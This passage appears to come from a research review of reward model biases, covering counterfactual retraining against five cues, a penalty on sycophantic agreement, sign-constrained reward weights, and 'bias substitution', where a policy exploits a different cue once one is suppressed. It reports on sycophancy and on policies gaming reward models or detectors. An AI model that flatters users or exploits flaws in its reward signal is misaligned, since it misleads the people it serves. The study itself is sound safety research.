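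A bias can have several origins, so a repair that fully removes one of them can still leave some bias. Suppose the labels favour longer answers by 0.41 in log-odds and the reward model favours them by 0.80. Removing all the amplification would still leave a preference of 0.41, and a developer who expected none would wrongly conclude that the repair had failed.

### Retraining against five cues

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to repair the reward models they had compared with people. For each of their five cues, they took training pairs in which neither answer showed the cue and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They kept the original labels, so the answer with the cue was the rejected one in every new pair. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 examples per cue.

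This remedy suits a model that favours a cue too strongly. Retraining reduced the models' average disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% of pairs to 32.5%. But disagreement rose on two cues, from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Cue | How often models chose it before, compared with people | Change in how often models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
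|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | More often | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | More often | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | More often | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | About as often | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Retraining made the models choose responses with each of the five cues less often, so a developer who checked only that would count five successes. For vagueness, jargon and length, the change brought the models closer to people's preferences. For structure and sycophancy, the models had no excess preference to remove, so retraining moved them further from people's preferences. A repair based on a mistaken diagnosis can therefore work as intended and still make the model worse.

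The two rises could be due to chance, since both intervals include zero. The intervals are probably too wide, because they treat the tests before and after retraining as separate samples, although both tests used the same pairs. The overall pattern is better supported than either rise alone, because disagreement fell for all three cues that models had chosen more often than people did, and for neither of the other two.

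A repair can also succeed for the wrong reason, as it did with jargon. Before retraining, the models seemed to have not learned people's dislike of jargon, rather than to have exaggerated a preference for it. Retraining cut how often they chose jargon from 47.5% to about 22%, close to people's 20.9%, apparently by teaching them that dislike.

A developer can avoid the worst of this by comparing the model with people on each cue before retraining. Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained models on the combined new pairs for length, jargon and vagueness, the three cues on which retraining had helped. The models' disagreement with people fell by 3.6 points on length, 15.1 on jargon and 17.9 on vagueness, while their average score on a general benchmark fell by only about 0.9%.

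Overcorrection may already affect widely used reward models. The newer models in *One Bias After Another* did worse when a correct solution was longer, and the researchers attribute this to training data that developers had curated against wordiness. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it by training the same models without the curation.

### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues think that sycophancy comes from raters' preferences and that removing it from the labels is often infeasible. Their repair therefore accepts the biased labels and changes only the reward used in policy training. They require that, when a user states a false belief, the trained policy agrees no more often than the starting model did. Of all the policies that meet this condition, they choose the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. They prove that there is exactly one,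 and that a developer can reach it by subtracting a penalty from the score of every agreeing answer:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda(x)\,A(x,y), \qquad \lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right\}$$

A is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the same average over its correcting answers. The ratio $m_1/m_0$ is the factor by which ordinary training would multiply the odds of agreement. If the ratio is 1 or less, training would not increase agreement, so the penalty is zero.

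In the simplest case, raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every mixed pair, so every agreeing answer scores 0.41 higher and the penalty is 0.41. In the earlier example about muscle turning into fat, where training at β = 1 raised agreement from 50% to 57%, the penalty is 0.30, which brings agreement back to 50%. The penalty lowers every agreeing answer's score by the same amount, so training still almost eliminates the absurd one.

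The penalty stops training from adding sycophancy but does not remove any that the starting model already had. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement and to recognise that the user's belief is false. Shapira and colleagues warn that users often only imply their views, and that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. They did not test the penalty, but they cite an experiment in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-N selection less sycophantic.

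The formula uses only the reward model's scores, so the penalty would work just as well if the backbone or an AI rater had caused the bias. The diagnosis matters more when they suggest that sycophancy in human preferences is a reason to use feedback from explicit rules or AI systems. Replacing people with AI raters for this reason could make sycophancy worse, because AI raters can favour it more strongly than people do.

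### Deciding the direction in advance

The reward in *From Constitutions to Control* is a weighted sum of scored behaviours. Gemma's weight on sycophancy was positive, so the researchers penalised sycophancy with increasing strength and trained language models on answers selected with each reward. They then asked each model to rate the same text twice, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings. The gap also narrowed for written arguments, although the training texts were poems and mathematical solutions.

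The researchers also tried a more general repair, constraining the signs of the weights before fitting them. Weights must be zero or more for desirable behaviours and zero or less for undesirable ones. The labels then determine the size of each weight but cannot reverse its sign. If an unconstrained fit would give sycophancy a weight of +0.3, the constrained fit will usually set it to zero. This removes the reward for sycophancy but doesn't penalise it, so a developer who wants a penalty still has to choose its size.

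Sign constraints require a value judgement about which behaviours are undesirable. That judgement is easy for sycophancy, but no single sign is right for length, because an extra paragraph may help one reader and waste another's time. The researchers left the weights on liberal and conservative argument unconstrained.

In another experiment, they put a known bias into the labels. Each label showed which of two jobs to recommend to a person, and they switched a growing share of the labels to match gender stereotypes. As that share grew, policies trained with ordinary reward models made more stereotyped recommendations, even of films, which were not in the training data. Policies trained with the weighted behaviours changed little, with or without sign constraints. One of the behaviours was treating comparable people differently, but none specified which group benefited, so the fitted weights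 could barely represent the stereotype.

Limiting what a reward can express is risky, because optimisation may exploit a behaviour that nobody included. The policies in these experiments had little opportunity to do so, because they learned from answers selected from a fixed pool. The rubric mentioned earlier that made answers longer shows the danger. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that about 90% of its weight was on items that rewarded the presence of something.

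### When one bias replaces another

That work uses the term "bias substitution" for cases where a repair suppresses one cue and the policy exploits another instead. In the length-penalty experiment described earlier, Llama 3.2 3B was trained against a Skywork reward model, with λ points of reward subtracted for every 100 tokens. Each figure for a trained policy is an average of four runs.

| | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
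|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Correct on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

They argue that reward models give hedged answers lower scores, and that a length penalty further encourages the policy to drop hedges. This may well explain the rise in confidence. But the gap between confidence and accuracy on the trivia questions grew from 24 to 43 points, and 15 of those 19 added points came from lower accuracy. The experiment doesn't show why accuracy fell. The size of the fall is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for the final accuracy runs from 29% to 52%.

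The penalty may be another example of a repair for a fault that was barely present, in this case length bias. Without it, training lengthened the answers by only 12 tokens, although a 256-token limit during training may have kept them short. *One Bias After Another* had also found that the same reward model slightly penalised long correct solutions in mathematics.

*Reward Bias Substitution* also contains a proof that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish removing a bias from relocating it. This holds even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The reason is that a repair affects the policy through the way features go together in the starting model's own answers, which the test set may not reflect. In the setting used for the proof, features follow bell curves and rewards are weighted sums. Removing a weight a on length then changes the trained policy's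 averages by

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\beta a\,\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{base}}(\text{confidence},\text{length}), \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\beta a\,\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{base}}(\text{quality},\text{length})$$

The covariances describe the starting model's answers. The table applies the formulas to four invented starting models, with βa equal to 1 and each covariance equal to 0.3, −0.3 or 0.

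| The starting model's longer answers are | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse, and equally confident | 0 | +0.3 | Bias removed |
| Worse, and less confident | +0.3 | +0.3 | Better answers, but overconfident |
| Better, and less confident | +0.3 | −0.3 | Bias relocated |
| Better, and equally confident | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the repair and the test answers are identical in all four rows, so the test scores are too. To tell the outcomes apart, a developer has to train one policy on the original reward and another on the repaired one, then compare the quality of their answers and the other cues in them. The researchers prove that this comparison is enough, though only for the cues that someone measures.

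They then looked for such evidence in 30 published works on reducing these biases, and none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. Answers got worse in at least one setting for five of the works, counting the researchers' own retests of two methods. Another twelve reported better answers but did not track other cues, and the remaining thirteen did not measure the effect on a policy's answers.

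One of the retests shows that a fixed test can mislead. The method fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the scores. Across answers to many prompts, this reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N selection only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength rose from 0.10 to 0.12. With the correction, the AllenAI reward model's accuracy when picking the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

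The other retest used the method from *One Bias After Another*, which finds and removes the direction in the network's internal state that separates long answers from short ones. On general prompts, this improved the picks of the four reward models that had favoured longer answers to the same prompt. The AllenAI model had slightly favoured shorter ones, and its repaired version won only 46.2% of comparisons with the original. The counterfactual retraining also helped only where there was an excess to remove, though five models are too few to be sure of the pattern.

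### Inferring an origin from a successful repair

Removing a bias by balancing the data doesn't show that training exaggerated it, because balancing would also remove a bias the model had copied accurately from the data. Repairs to the finished reward model are even weaker evidence of a bias's origin. The method in *One Bias After Another* reduced both an older model's preference for long solutions and newer models' aversion to them. It also worked for hedging and the order of answers, but not for sycophancy. That difference probably depends on how the network represents each cue, which is a separate question from where the bias came from.

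Liu and colleagues, who built the Arena-StyleConflict test, developed a repair that can help developers even if they never learn what caused the bias. It edits only the final scoring layer, and for each new dataset it picks the cues that most affect the scores. Average accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict rose from 33% to 51%, but almost any method that weakens the reward for length should do better on that test. A more informative result is that policies trained with an edited reward were less wordy and less sycophantic, while an AI judge rated their quality about the same.

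A repair is evidence of where a bias came from only if it changes a single suspected source. Training a different backbone on the same pairs would test the backbone, having people relabel an AI rater's pairs would test the AI rater, and giving the same raters more time would test whether they took shortcuts. Adding labels of the same kind is a cheap way to narrow the options. If the reward model favours a cue more than the labels do, and the gap shrinks as data grows, the excess came from training or the backbone. If the two already match, the cause lies in the labels, and adding more of them won't help distinguish raters who liked the cue from raters who were in a hurry.

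An unsuccessful repair is ambiguous too, because the correction may have been too strong or may have removed something useful. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends repeating the repair at partial strength. If a weaker version improves the answers, the full version was too strong, and if every strength makes them worse, the cue was carrying real information about quality. In the length-penalty experiment, halving the penalty still gave no improvement on trivia, though 52% is too close to 56% to be conclusive. The test also needs a measure of quality that doesn't favour the cue. Trivia questions provide one for accuracy, but there is no comparable answer key for length.
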